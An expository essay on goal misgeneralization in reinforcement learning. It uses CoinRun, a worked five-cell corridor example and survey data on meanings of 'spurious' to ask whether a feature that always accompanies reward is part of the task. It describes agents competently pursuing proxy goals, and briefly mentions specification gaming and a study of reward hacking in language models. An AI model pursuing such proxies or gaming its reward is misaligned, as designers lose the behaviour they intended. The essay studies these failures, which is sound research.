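# When a feature that accompanies reward in every training level is part of the task and when it is a spurious cue

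## The CoinRun case and the meanings of "spurious"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, its reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Nothing in this process specifies what the reward is for. Suppose two features of the environment accompany reward in every training attempt. Researchers will often call one of them the task and the other a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts reward in training but isn't part of the task. Their grounds for this distinction are less obvious than they seem. The usual example is a small video game called CoinRun.

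In a game of this kind, a *level* is one layout of platforms, obstacles and prizes, and an *episode* is one attempt at it. The *level generator* is the program that builds levels from random seeds, which are integers that fix every random choice. It places everything in a level, so it also determines which features occur together. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. The *reward signal* consists of the rewards the agent actually received in training, whereas the reward function also has values for situations that never came up. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its *return* is the total reward of one episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. The *training distribution* is how often each kind of level occurs in training, and the *deployment distribution* is how often each kind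 occurs where people later use or test the agent.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put these notions into symbols. A reward function is a map $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and gives a number. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

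$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the rewards that come late. They use "reward function" and "goal" as two names for one thing, which makes it easy to compare several goals in a single environment, since the levels and the physics stay put and only $R$ changes. The convention is handy, but it covers goals that somebody has written down. Whether a trained agent has a goal, and which one, is a separate matter that an observer has to judge from what the agent does.

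### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers at the AI company OpenAI created CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019; first circulated in 2018) describes it as a much simpler relative of platform games like *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent controls a character that starts on the far left of the level. A single coin lies on the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between, and touching an obstacle kills the character immediately. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent isn't told these rules. It receives only the reward and a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character.

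The episode ends when the agent collects its only reward, so the return is easy to calculate. If the coin is worth 10, as it is in a later version of the game, and $\gamma$ is 0.999, an agent that reaches the coin after 50 steps has a return of about 9.5, and one that takes 500 steps has a return of about 6.1. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an optimal run takes between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. An agent that dies on the way gets nothing, so the return depends mostly on reaching the coin alive and less on how quickly the agent gets there.

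Cobbe and colleagues write that the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level." The last clause could be part of the assignment or just a remark about where the coin is. Their reward rule, a few sentences later, mentions only the coin. Both readings of the goal fit the game, because every level put the coin at the end. The same paper includes a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters coins at random over the level and gives 1 for each coin and a bonus of 9 for collecting them all. Running right and stopping there would be a poor strategy in that game. But it was a separate environment, and no CoinRun agent trained on it.

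The OpenAI group was studying memorization. Many researchers at the time trained and tested their agents on the same levels, which made it hard to know whether an agent had learned to play or had memorized those levels. CoinRun's generator can draw on about four billion seeds, so the group could train on one set of levels and test on another. With the deeper of the first two networks they compared, an agent trained on 100 levels solved about 99 percent of those but only 67 percent of new ones. An agent with an unlimited supply of training levels solved 98 percent of new ones. That is impressive generalization across obstacles and layouts, but it doesn't show whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level, because the new levels came from the same generator and the coin was on the far right in all of them. A policy for either goal would have got the same score.

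The two readings are the *coin goal* (touch the coin) and the *end goal* (reach the end of the level). In 2021, a group formed at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, ran an experiment that separated the two goals, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). They trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then, with no further training, they put the agent into levels where the coin was at a random spot that the character could reach. The reward function still gave 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else.

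The agent ran to the end, dodging enemies and clearing obstacles as well as ever, and generally ignored the coin. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) add in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the LessWrong post that announced the result, that the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident but often missed it. This matters for interpreting the scores, because even an agent that could not see coins would pick up a few that lay in its path. Jacob Hilton, who had helped to build the version of the game that they used, commented under the post that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end.

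It is a little less clear how to describe the end goal. In training, the end of the level is both the place furthest to the right and the place with a tall wall, so "go right" and "go to the wall" would look identical. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached such a wall, it went through and kept going right. But the agent also has a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and is used to train the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. "End goal" is thus a convenient label for several possible goals that further tests can distinguish. The same would presumably be true of "coin goal" if anyone had trained an agent that pursued coins, since it might be pursuing round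 yellow things or things that end the episode.

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Their test was the first published demonstration, and a good deal of work has followed. They went on to vary how often the coin moved during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for training methods that seek out levels where pursuing the rival goals leads to different behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to fetch coloured shapes in mazes and then offered each agent pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all. The agents' choices were fairly orderly, and the shape of the object in training usually influenced them more than its colour. These results bear on which goal an agent will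 learn, but they don't explain why the other goal was the right one.

### What people mean by "spurious"

Langosco and colleagues mostly use the word "proxy" for the feature that their agent followed. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) uses a stronger word, treating the CoinRun test as the canonical example of a policy that competently pursues a "spurious feature". It also introduces a language-model counterpart, a multiple-choice training set in which the right answer is always option A, and the model learns to favour that position. Most readers will readily call the position spurious because they know what exams are for, but the training set doesn't contain that information.

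In statistics, "spurious" has a fairly definite meaning. A correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other, so that it comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. On a common view of causation, one checks this by changing one variable and seeing whether the other changes. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate, although altering the tide would not change the light. This correlation is spurious but stable, and one could predict tides from the brightness of the night reasonably well. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that in the regression models they study, relying on a non-causal feature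 can improve performance as long as the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense can therefore still be reliable and appropriate to use.

Machine-learning researchers seldom stick to that meaning. To find out what they mean instead, Bell and Wang searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a freely available text. From a random sample of 200, they removed irrelevant and weak papers, leaving 49, and added 16 found through bibliographies. They each read and coded these 65 papers independently, then compared notes and agreed on a codebook. With a research assistant, they screened the remaining 513 papers in the same way and applied the codebook to the 222 they kept, for a final sample of 287.

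They found four working meanings, which they call pragmatic frames. Their running example is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heatmaps of the network's activity showed that it had learned to detect a metal token in the corner of the image, which radiology technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital and therefore how common pneumonia was among the patients there. The token does not cause pneumonia, and there are at least four other possible objections to using it as a cue.

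| Meaning of "spurious" | What a model should use instead | Complaint about the metal token | Papers in Bell and Wang's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Features relevant to the task | The token has nothing to do with diagnosing lungs | 104 (36%) |
| Not generalizable | Features that still predict on unseen data | The trick fails at a hospital with other habits | 126 (44%) |
| Not human-like | Features a person would use for the same task | No physician would diagnose this way | 53 (18%) |
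| Harmful | Features that cause no social or ethical harm | Patients may get a wrong diagnosis | 80 (28%) |
| Non-causal | Features that cause the outcome | The token does not produce the disease | 12 (4%) |

A paper could count under several headings, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. (The last row of the printed table has "Casual", evidently a slip for "Causal".) The 4 percent figure is the most striking, and it is too far from the others to depend much on how the coders handled borderline cases. I put less weight on the finding that four frames were enough, because the second, larger round of reading started from a codebook that already contained those four. The readers watched for others, but people tend to find the categories they bring. Bell and Wang say that the list is not exhaustive.

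A correlation can be open to one of these objections and not another. If every hospital in the country adopted the same token habits as the original three, and kept them, the objection about unseen data would disappear but the objection about relevance would remain. Bell and Wang point out that each of the four objections also depends on further choices, and they conclude that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder." Researchers who speak of features that "generalize" rarely specify to which data, and no pattern holds in all possible data. Appeals to human-likeness assume that we know how humans do the task, and they fit poorly with the aim of building systems that do it better. A real correlation can still lead to harm. Online abuse targets minorities more than others, and a filter that exploits this deletes harmless posts in which people mention their own identity. To illustrate relevance,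 Bell and Wang show a photograph from the image collection ImageNet, labeled "tench", of an angler holding up a tench. The angler is irrelevant only because the label set has a word for the fish and none for him.

Several formal definitions of "spurious" assume an answer to the question in dispute. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ as spuriously correlated whenever $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$ in the training data, meaning that knowing the attribute changes the odds of the label. Applied literally to CoinRun, this makes the coin as spurious as the end of the level, since touching the coin changes the odds of reward as much as anything could. The formula gives sensible results only if someone has already decided which attributes are candidates for $A$. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye,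 Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, first describes spurious features as "non-essential" and liable to change when the data change, which combines relevance and generalizability, and only afterwards gives the statistical sense. Its formal definition concerns an attribute that appears with more than one label in the training set, like a background that appears behind two kinds of animal. In CoinRun, the agent never reaches the end of the level without reward during training, so the end of the level is not spurious under this definition.

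Even a definition that uses the word "causal" can depend on more than causation. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. In one run they put a tag resembling a web-index entry in front of every factual question. When they later attached the tag to school mathematics problems, the model called the search tool on 40.1 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent without the tag. They define a spurious attribute as one that correlates with the label in training but is "not causally related to the task". A task is harder to place in a causal diagram than a label, and what counts as related to the task depends on what one takes the task to be. This ambiguity doesn't matter in their experiment, because the researchers inserted the tag themselves and knew that it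 had no connection with whether a question needed a search.

CoinRun has no such easy answer. If the task is to get the coin, the end of the level is irrelevant, but the original description of the goal mentions both. The goal of reaching the end fails to generalize to the levels that Langosco and colleagues built, but it generalizes perfectly to every level the original generator can produce. Human-likeness is not much help either, because a person used to platform games might well run to the right too if given no instructions. Nor does harm distinguish the two features, since missing a coin hurts nobody. Three other tests have a better chance of separating them. The intent test, a stricter version of relevance, makes the coin the task and the end of the level a spurious cue, because the designer meant the agent to get the coin. Under the deployment test, a stricter version of generalizability,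 the spurious feature is the one that stops accompanying reward in the levels where people will use the agent. Under the causal test, which is the statistician's own criterion, a feature belongs to the task if changing it while everything else stays fixed changes the reward.

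## Goals that earn the same reward on every training level

All three tests are meant to distinguish goals that earn the same reward in training, so it helps to know how completely those rewards match. Two features have *perfect training correlation* when they occur together in every training level. Touching the coin and reaching the end are such a pair in levels from the original CoinRun generator. Because this definition describes levels but training acts on policies, Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by comparing the best policies for each goal.

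They start from two reward functions, a true goal $R$ and a rival $\tilde R$, which they call the proxy goal. A level $\theta$ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is a *distinguishing level* if at least one policy does as well as possible by the proxy goal but worse than possible by the true goal. The full definition adds a margin $C$, so a level is $C$-distinguishing only if some such policy falls short on the true goal by more than $C$. With $C=0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the share of distinguishing levels in training. In the CoinRun experiment, where the coin never moved during training, $\alpha$ was 0.

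### A corridor with five cells

CoinRun is too big to work through by hand, but a much smaller game has the same tie between goals. A corridor has five ground cells, numbered 0 to 4, and a ledge above cell 2. The agent starts on cell 0. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or it jumps. A jump from cell 2 puts it on the ledge, and a jump from any other cell does nothing. Stepping left off the ledge drops it onto cell 1, and stepping right drops it onto cell 3. In the training level the coin lies on cell 4. The only difference in the *changed level* is that the coin lies on the ledge. An episode ends when the agent touches the coin, or after ten steps.

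The coin goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent touches the coin, and the end goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first enters cell 4. Each gives 0 on all other steps. The *end-runner* policy always moves right, and the *coin-seeker* policy takes the shortest route to the coin. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth $0.9^3=0.729$ on the fourth step and $0.9^2=0.81$ on the third.

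| Policy | Training level, coin goal | Training level, end goal | Changed level, coin goal | Changed level, end goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-runner | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Coin-seeker | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 |

In the changed level, the end-runner passes under the coin, reaches cell 4 on its fourth step and stays there until time runs out. The coin-seeker reaches the ledge on its third step, which ends the episode before it can get to cell 4. Without discounting, every non-zero entry would be 1.

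The tie in the training level extends beyond these two policies. Entering cell 4 and touching the coin are the same event in that level, so the two reward functions give the same reward at every step, whatever the agent does. If someone replaced the line of code for the coin goal with one for the end goal and reran the training with the same random seeds, every reward would be the same. Every adjustment to the agent would therefore be the same too, and training would produce an identical agent.

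It follows that more training levels of this kind can't help. Let $D$ be the complete training record, with all observations, actions and rewards. An observer who wants to infer the reward function from $D$ can compare the two goals with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{end}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid \text{coin})}{P(D\mid \text{end})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}.$$

The middle fraction is 1 because both goals predict exactly the same rewards, and it is still 1 after a billion levels. If the observer ends up favouring the coin, they either favoured it beforehand or used information from outside the training record.

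### Why the definition needs a true goal

The changed level is distinguishing because the end-runner is optimal for the end goal but earns 0 under the coin goal, when 0.81 was available. The level would also be distinguishing if the end goal were the true one, because the coin-seeker would miss out on 0.729. Swapping the two goals can change the classification, however. If the ledge with the coin on it is too high to reach, every policy earns 0 under the coin goal, so every policy is optimal for it, including the end-runner. The level is then non-distinguishing if the coin goal is the true one, but distinguishing if the end goal is, because an agent that stands still on cell 0 is optimal for the coin goal but earns 0 under the end goal.

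This case occurs in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in small mazes with randomly placed walls, where the rival goal was to reach the top left corner. In about 7 percent of the mazes that their generator produced with the cheese in a random place, walls sealed off the cheese, so the mouse had no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner.

The asymmetry is deliberate, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues want to know whether training in a level discourages policies that pursue the proxy goal at the expense of the true one. Rewards in training come from $R$ and never from $\tilde R$, so the reverse case doesn't interest them. They describe distinguishing levels as only "possibly" distinguishing because a particular policy that pursues the proxy goal may lose no reward there. Suppose the coin lay on the ground at cell 2. An agent heading for cell 4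 would run into it, and the episode would end. No policy could reach cell 4, so all policies would be equally good by the end goal, including the one that stands still and never gets the coin. The level would therefore be distinguishing, yet the end-runner would collect the coin on its second step and earn 0.9, the highest return possible.

None of this determines which goal is the true one. The definition takes $R$ and $\tilde R$ as given, and in the corridor's training level the inclusion holds in both directions, so a reader could swap the labels without contradicting any reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward signal favours the true goal in the distinguishing levels. They note that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, and suggest that later work could treat the true goal itself as underspecified there. Their purpose is to compare training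 methods, and a stipulated goal is good enough for that, but it would be circular to cite the definition as a reason why the coin is the task.

### Standing at the end without the coin

Two reward functions can agree on every state that a level allows, or only on the states that the agent visits. The corridor's training level shows the first kind of agreement, because the agent can't reach cell 4 without touching the coin. The goals disagree only in situations that the level doesn't contain, so no amount of exploration would reveal the difference.

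If the training level also had an upper walkway from the ledge to a spot directly above cell 4, and the end goal counted any position at the far end, high or low, an agent on it could reach the end without the coin. The coin goal gives 0 for this and the end goal gives 1. An agent that did this even once would receive a reward of 0, which would refute the end goal as an account of the reward function. If the agent never went up, the record would be the same as before. The level would still be non-distinguishing, because the upper route takes five steps and the ground route takes four, so the best policies for the end goal stay on the ground and pick up the coin.

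Something similar may hold in CoinRun itself. The coin lies next to the end wall, and a character that jumps at the last moment is presumably above the coin for a few frames before landing on it. Those frames count against the end goal if it is worded as "get as far right as the coin", because the character would achieve that slightly before the reward. The wording "reach the spot where the coin lies" would fit every reward.

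The record can also contain enough information to distinguish two goals without that information affecting training. For example, a *progress goal* rewards the agent at each step for its change of position, with 1 for moving a cell to the right and −1 for moving a cell to the left. In the training corridor, the best policy for this goal is again to move right four times. The progress goal would give rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 along the way, but the agent actually receives 0, 0, 0, 1, so a reader of the record can rule out the progress goal as the source of the rewards. A policy that pursues progress still earns the full return, so training creates no pressure to change it.

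Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a roughly similar case in their "Monster Gridworld", where an agent gets 1 for each apple it eats and −1 whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always around, so shields are useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Shah and colleagues point out that training contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals, because the rewards came from apples and never from shields. Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in a maze where the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. After training in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, the agent was tested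 in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests.

These agents missed information in their training rewards. An agent trained on the unaltered corridor, or on CoinRun with the coin always at the end, received no such information, except in those few frames in mid-air.

### More than two candidates

More than two goals can earn the same reward in training. In the training corridor, the same four moves to the right would serve an agent whose goal is to touch the coin, reach cell 4, reach the last cell, touch the right-hand wall or end the episode quickly. Lengthening the corridor would separate "cell 4" from "the last cell", but separating the others would require further changes. Contrived goals also fit, such as "touch the coin if it is on the ground, and otherwise run to the end." A reward function can match all the rewards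 received so far and take any values elsewhere, so a finite set of levels can never rule out every alternative, although most of them are too odd for anyone to worry about.

The CoinRun agent's policy and critic fitted different candidate goals. In the test with walls that the character could walk through, the policy kept moving right, whereas the critic's value estimate was highest in front of the wall. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. The coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage. They also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they interpreted the maps cautiously and allowed that the coin might matter somewhat.

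If the policy had followed the critic's estimates, the character would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Langosco and colleagues call the policy's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the policy learned from the critic's estimates, which were themselves based on the wrong feature.

The result is convincing for these agents, but it makes it hard to name a single goal that the agent learned. No training level brought the two parts into conflict. Neither "move right" nor "get to the wall" involves the coin, so "end goal" is still a fair summary.

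### Training with exceptions

Suppose 2 percent of the corridor training levels are copies of the changed level, with rewards from the coin goal, so the correlation is no longer perfect. An agent that runs to cell 4 in one of these copies gets a reward of 0, whereas the end goal would give 1. If the rewards contain no noise, this one episode reduces the probability of the end goal to zero, because the middle fraction in Bayes' rule, which was still 1 after a billion ordinary levels, becomes infinite.

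The exceptions are strong evidence for the coin goal, but they put only weak pressure on the policy to pursue it. The best possible average return over this mixture is $0.98\times0.729+0.02\times0.81\approx0.731$, and the end-runner averages about 0.714, which is about 2 percent less. If only one level in 100,000 were an exception, the end-runner would lose about 0.000008 of average return, and an imperfect training algorithm might never correct its behavior. The training record gives grounds for preferring the coin goal only if it includes exceptions, and even then there is still the practical problem of getting an agent to learn that goal.

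Experiments support this, though the number of exceptions an agent needs varies a good deal. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of 2 percent helped greatly, and larger shares helped more. They didn't test anything between 0 and 2 percent. As a baseline for complete indifference, they also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end missed it a little less often than that, so saying that this agent "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

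Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in 2022 with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and nearly 100 million training levels, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agent also ran to the end. Making the coin invisible barely changed its rewards, which suggests that it picked up coins only by bumping into them. This is hard to reconcile fully with the small sensitivity to coins that Langosco and colleagues saw, but the two groups used different agents and measures, and a weak response to coins could easily appear in one setup and not the other. The companion web page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows videos of the agent reaching the end without the coin and waiting until the episode times out with no reward, much as the end-runner does on cell 4.

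Shah and colleagues then let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the training levels. The resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left of any it had seen in training. They call this mild diversity, and the coin did stay close to the end of the level in training, but it was often not at the end. They chose positions in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so if the choice was uniform and included both ends of the range, the coin was short of the end in about two levels out of three. In CoinRun, it was enough to use either a few exceptions that could lie anywhere, as Langosco and colleagues did, or many that lay close to the end, as Shah and colleagues did.

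Exceptions near the usual location had less effect in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to fetch cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still ran to that corner when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, since the correlation was now imperfect. A plausible reason is that a mouse that goes to the corner first and finds the cheese a few steps away loses only a few steps' discount, so most of these levels would be distinguishing only for a small margin $C$.

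Abdel Sadek and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in 2025, using three simpler games modelled on the earlier ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. When distinguishing levels were rare, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced agents that followed the proxy goal, which agrees with a theorem they prove about average return. In the maze with the corner, the mouse reliably went for the cheese only when the share reached about 10 percent. In a second maze, where the mouse could instead go for a dish that always held the cheese in ordinary levels, 1 percent was enough.

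Longer training helped only somewhat. In the dish maze, with exceptions in 0.1 percent of levels, the ordinary agent gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. With still fewer exceptions, it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. These methods favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best return, and one of them could also edit levels during training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese to a random place, it produced agents that went for the cheese even though the original generator supplied no exceptions. This is consistent with the argument from Bayes' rule, because the edited levels were themselves exceptions and the agent trained on them.

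One variation changed how the agent observed the levels but not the levels themselves. The mouse's observation is a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing, and in the main experiments six identical grids marked the dish while one marked the cheese. With a single grid for each, all the training methods worked fairly well even when exceptions were rare. Extra copies of the dish grid made ordinary training much more likely to go wrong, although they add no information and don't change which object earns reward. The number of exceptions an agent needs therefore depends partly on the agent and its inputs, so a figure such as 2 percent or 10 percent doesn't measure how firmly a feature belongs to the task.

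### Inferring rewards from behaviour

The same kind of gap appeared earlier in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where an observer watches an agent that behaves optimally and tries to work out its reward function. In general, infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reasons into two groups. They call the harmless ones *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour. *Experimental unidentifiability*, which is more serious, arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour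 in some other environment.

Shah and colleagues give an example with an assistant that books flights. Alice's choices depend on cost, the number of stops and whether she flies at night, with weights $c$, $s$ and $n$. In two past bookings she took a non-stop night flight over cheaper or daytime alternatives with a stop. Her choices imply only that

$$3c\ge s,\qquad n\ge c+s,\qquad c+n\ge s.$$

Alice's real weights are $(-1,-5,-3)$, so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. The weights $(1,-5,2)$ also satisfy all three conditions, but they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant that learned those weights could pick the worst available flight for Alice when the two sets of weights favor different flights.

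Amin and Singh's remedy is to watch the agent in more than one environment. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, and they show that an observer can identify the reward function up to this equivalence. If the observer can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. If the choice of environments is restricted, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal. The later *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also relies on multiple tasks. It notes that the ambiguity remains in a proposal where a human and a machine act together to resolve the machine's uncertainty, because that proposal considers only one environment.

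Langosco and colleagues observe that the tie between the coin goal and the end goal in CoinRun is of the experimental kind, because the two goals aren't behaviourally equivalent and a single changed level shows the difference. The comparison with Amin and Singh's setting isn't exact, because their observer sees behaviour but no rewards, while the CoinRun agent receives rewards and has to find the behaviour. When the observer sees only the path an agent took, the observations constrain the policy only in the states along that path. The CoinRun agent likewise learns the value of the reward function only where it has been. It can choose where to walk in a level but, unlike the observer, can't ask for a level with the coin somewhere else.

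### Underspecified training

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the corresponding term is *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* to describe a training procedure that could return many different predictors that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They contrast it with a structural failure, where relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training distribution. Their example is a network that diagnoses skin cancer and relies on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so a network that looked only at the skin would be less accurate on the training distribution.

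In CoinRun, the coin-seeker does as well as the end-runner on every training level, so there is no such sacrifice. The same kind of network can learn to seek coins when they are placed randomly during training. D'Amour and colleagues trace underspecified failures to a lack of *positivity*, a condition from causal inference that every relevant combination of features has some chance of occurring. The combination "at the end, no coin" had little or no chance of occurring in CoinRun. In the ink example, the difficulty would remain even if every combination were present, as long as the marks carried information that the skin did not.

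Agents trained with different random seeds can all learn the same goal even when the training rewards don't favour it. Langosco and colleagues report that CoinRun agents run to the end of the level across several seeds. This seems to count against underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues recognise by differences between networks. They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds and found that they did equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on tests designed to probe what they had learned. A structural failure should affect all the networks alike. But a bias in the learner can also produce a uniform result, by leading it to the same goal each time among goals that earn equal reward. The copied dish grids show how easily one can create such a bias without changing the rewards. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend towards proxies that are simpler to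 detect or that give more frequent feedback. This would explain why the agents run to the end every time, but it gives no reason to call the end the wrong place to go.

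## The designer's intent as the test

People who call the end of the level the wrong place to go usually appeal to the designer's intent. They argue that a task is whatever its designer wants done, and that the designer of CoinRun wanted the agent to touch the coin, so reaching the end is incidental.

Definitions of goal misgeneralization usually refer to the designer's intent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes it as behaviour that competently advances a goal, "but not the intended one". *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) writes $G$ for "our intended goal" and $G'$ for the goal the agent appears to pursue. Langosco and colleagues refer to the "intended objective", but their formal definition equates this with the reward function $R$ used in training. Equating the two is harmless if the reward function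 captures exactly what the designer wanted, but it often doesn't.

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind introduced terms for three kinds of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants. The *design specification* is what the designer writes down, such as a reward function. The *revealed specification* is the objective that an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally it would do so within a certain time and without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behaviour may match neither the formula nor what the designer wanted.

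A reward can fail to capture what the designer wanted, or an agent can learn behaviour that doesn't match the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call the first kind of failure specification gaming, and give the example of a student who is rewarded for right answers and copies someone else's homework. CoinRun is usually classed as the second kind, on the grounds that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, and only its behaviour differed. This classification depends on knowing the ideal specification, which Rudner and Toner call a "hypothetical description", and nobody published one for CoinRun.

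### What the designers of CoinRun wanted

The game's name contains both "coin" and "run", and the original description mentions the coin and the end of the level in a single clause. Platform-game convention, if anything, favours the end as the goal. Players of *Sonic the Hedgehog* pick up rings along the way but complete a level by reaching its end, so they could easily take a lone coin beside the last wall for a finish line. However, the same OpenAI group also built CoinRun-Platforms, where the agent has to gather coins from all over the level. That suggests they thought of coins as things to collect, though it is weak evidence about a different game.

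The reward code is better evidence, because the designers had to get it right for the game to work, and it gives a reward only for touching the coin. However, a programmer who wants to reward finishing needs an event that the program can detect, and a collision with an object at the finish is a convenient one. A designer who cares only about agents that can get through obstacle courses might put a coin at the end of every course as a marker and write a rule that gives a reward of 10 when the character touches it. Her game would be identical to CoinRun, and training in it would produce the same agent.

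Now someone moves the coins, and the agent runs past them to the wall. This designer is pleased, because the agent has learned what she wanted and a misplaced marker doesn't distract it. If it had turned back for a coin, she would have said it had learned the wrong goal.

Under the intent test, whether a feature is spurious depends on what the designer wanted, and inspecting the levels, the rewards or the network can't settle it. A test can reasonably depend on this, since whether a shopper has brought home the wrong bread also depends on what someone asked for. But the claim that the designer wanted the coin is then a claim about what a few people at OpenAI had in mind in 2018, and their project gave them little reason to have a preference. If asked, they would probably have said "the coin", but they were studying memorization, and for that an agent that ran to the end was as good as one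 that looked for the coin.

### Whose intent counts

Langosco and colleagues were designers too, and the coin was the goal in their experiment because they decided it was, whatever the OpenAI group had thought. They could as easily have placed the coins at random and given a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The same agent would then have done about as well as in training, and an agent that looked for coins would have had the wrong goal. The test levels therefore show what the experimenters counted as success, but they aren't independent evidence that this was the right thing to count.

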